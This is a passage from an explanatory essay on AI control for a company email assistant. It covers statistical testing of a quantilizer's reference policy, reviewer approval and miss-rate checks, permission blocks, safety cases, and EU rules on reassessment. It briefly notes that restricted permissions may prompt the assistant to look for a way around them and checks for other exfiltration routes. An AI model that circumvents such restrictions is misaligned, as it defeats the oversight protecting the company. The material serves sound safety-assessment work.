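If one test results in harm, the company needs about 474,000 tests in total to support the same limit. A reference policy that only just meets the requirement, with a true harm rate of 1 in 100,000, has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without harm. With a true rate of 1 in a million, the chance is 74%. If the tests come in families of 25 similar requests with a correlation of 0.1, as in Kaur's example, the company needs about a million tests.

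The company could instead test the quantilizer directly, which would take only 3,000 clean tests. But those tests would cover only one goal, because a quantilizer with a different goal selects different actions. The limit based on the reference policy holds for every goal with the same q, so testing the reference policy takes fewer tests only if the company has more than 1/q goals, or 100 in this case. With fewer goals, testing the reference policy may still be safer if the tests could cause damage.

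Requiring approval can take less work. If the reference policy proposes harmful actions at a rate of at most p, and reviewers miss at most a share m of them, the quantilizer completes harmful actions at a rate of at most p × m/q. To measure m, the company can mix harmful drafts written by the reference policy with ordinary ones. If reviewers catch all 30 of 30 harmful drafts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% on the share they miss.

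| Arrangement | Clean tests of the reference policy | Harmful drafts that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 300,000 | 0 |
| Approval, with at most 10% missed | 30,000 | 30 |
| Approval, with at most 1% missed | 3,000 | 300 |

When reviewers must approve drafts, the calculation depends on two measured limits. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. Reviewers may become less careful when harmful drafts are rare, so the company should keep adding some to the drafts they review.

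Suppose each test costs 50 cents to run and judge. Approval with a 10% miss rate then saves $135,000 in testing, not counting the cost of the 30 drafts. But if staff review 5,000 emails a day at ten seconds each, review takes about 14 staff hours a day. At $40 an hour, that uses up the saving in about 240 working days. Approval is therefore a good choice for a trial period or for rare, dangerous actions, but it is expensive for routine email.

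Removing a permission may take the least work. If the mail server refuses to deliver the assistant's messages to outside addresses, the company doesn't need to know how often the assistant would misuse that permission. It does need to check that the block works, that the assistant has no other way to send information out, such as sharing a file by link, and that the assistant stops trying after a refusal. Staff then have to send outside emails themselves.

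### Are there too many settings to test?

One objection is that no company could repeat these tests for every setting. If each of the six parts of a setting has five possible versions, there are 15,625 combinations. At 300,000 tests per combination, the total is about 4.7 billion tests.

Grouping similar settings reduces this number. The company might treat all internal emails as one group and all outside emails as another, if the harm rate is similar throughout each group. It could also draw its tests from all the settings in proportion to their use. Then 300,000 clean tests are enough to put an upper bound on the average harm rate, however many settings there are. But the average can be low even when one setting is dangerous. If the policy does harm once in 1,000 tasks in a setting that accounts for 1% of use, that setting adds only 1 in 100,000 to the average. Settings where harm could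 be serious therefore need separate tests.

Another approach is to test only the worst case, such as the broadest permissions with unreliable tools and hostile users, and assume that every other setting is safer. But it is hard to know which setting is worst, because broad permissions make mistakes more damaging, while narrow ones lead to more refusals and may prompt the assistant to look for a way around the restrictions.

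The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows similar reasoning about models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a FAR.AI talk, describes a developer that trains three sizes of a model together, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar protections to a smaller one. This makes sense for dangers that depend on ability, but less so for failures that don't, such as those of the teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments.

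A safety case can combine tests with other reasons for confidence. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, cite a UK defence standard under which a safety case has to justify one application in one operating environment. They recommend an argument about the whole system, in which evidence about the model is only one part. A safety case for the assistant might rest on four claims:

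- The mail server blocks the assistant's messages to outside addresses.
- The file store keeps deleted files for 30 days.
- The assistant stops when a system refuses a call.
- Tests put an upper limit on the rate of harmful internal emails.

If the company later allows outside email, the first claim no longer holds and the fourth doesn't cover the new messages, but the other two may still stand. The safety case therefore shows which tests to repeat. It also makes some tests unnecessary, because the company can check a mail-server rule without measuring how often the assistant would break it.

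Safety cases have been in use since 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them after a reactor fire at Windscale. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that they work, and say that companies adopt them because the approach seems sensible. They warn that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006. They also note that safety cases for frontier models usually assess dangerous abilities in isolation from any particular deployment. A company that gives its model email access therefore can't tell from such a case which claims still hold.

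### When the rules require a new assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must reassess a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. CERRE's examples include new functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the modified system counts as a new one, and under the Commission's *Article 43*, it needs a new conformity assessment even if only its current user will keep using it. Systems that continue to learn are exempt if the provider planned and documented the changes beforehand.

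In a new assessment, EU product guidance, which CERRE cites, lets a provider reuse earlier tests of anything that the modification does not affect. Providers have an incentive to describe the original system broadly, so that later changes count as foreseen. This is harmless only if their tests cover the whole range they describe.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An exempt system may therefore cause more harm when an operator gives it to more vulnerable users, yet remain exempt because its design has not changed. Systems intended for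 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The company's assistant would probably not count as high-risk unless staff used it for a purpose such as ranking job candidates. CERRE discusses a general-purpose chat system that gains tools and then contributes to high-risk work, although no one deployed it for that purpose. It concludes that the current rules fit such cases poorly. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

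The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary EU code for developers of models that could pose systemic risks. Developers who sign it agree to run short evaluations at trigger points they choose, for example when user access, the computing power used to run the model, or "affordances" change. Affordances are what a model can do through the tools and systems around it. The table compares these triggers with the changes to the assistant.

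| Change | AI Act, for a high-risk system | Code of practice, for the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or wider permissions | Counts if unforeseen and if it affects compliance | Can trigger a short evaluation as a change in affordances |
| Longer tasks | Counts on the same conditions | Can trigger one if the model uses more computing power |
| Different users | Counts if the intended purpose changes, otherwise unclear | Can trigger one as a change in user access |
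| New instructions | Counts if unforeseen and if it affects compliance or purpose | Not among the listed examples |
| Change in a connected system | Unclear if no single system has a substantial modification | Developers should consider software that they can foresee around the model |

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code also submit a model report before release and update it as risks change. Grounds for an update include material changes in a model's abilities or use, such as when it gains tools. The developer then repeats the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate. However, the code applies to the model's developer, who may never learn that a customer has connected the model to a mail server.

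Developers' own frameworks contain similar triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered significant changes to how the company deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if those changes meant its earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for companies following the EU code, with sections on similarly safe models and on updating model reports.

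Some proposals focus on whether the model itself has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. This test would detect a model that starts refusing fewer requests, but not one that behaves the same after somebody connects it to a live database.

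The company can set a stricter trigger for itself. Every night, software could compare the assistant's current tools, permissions and instructions with the recorded setting. If they differ, it could switch off email sending until the matched tests have run again. This check won't detect a change in who uses the assistant or in what strangers write to it, so the company also has to keep sampling real tasks and comparing them with the ones it tested.
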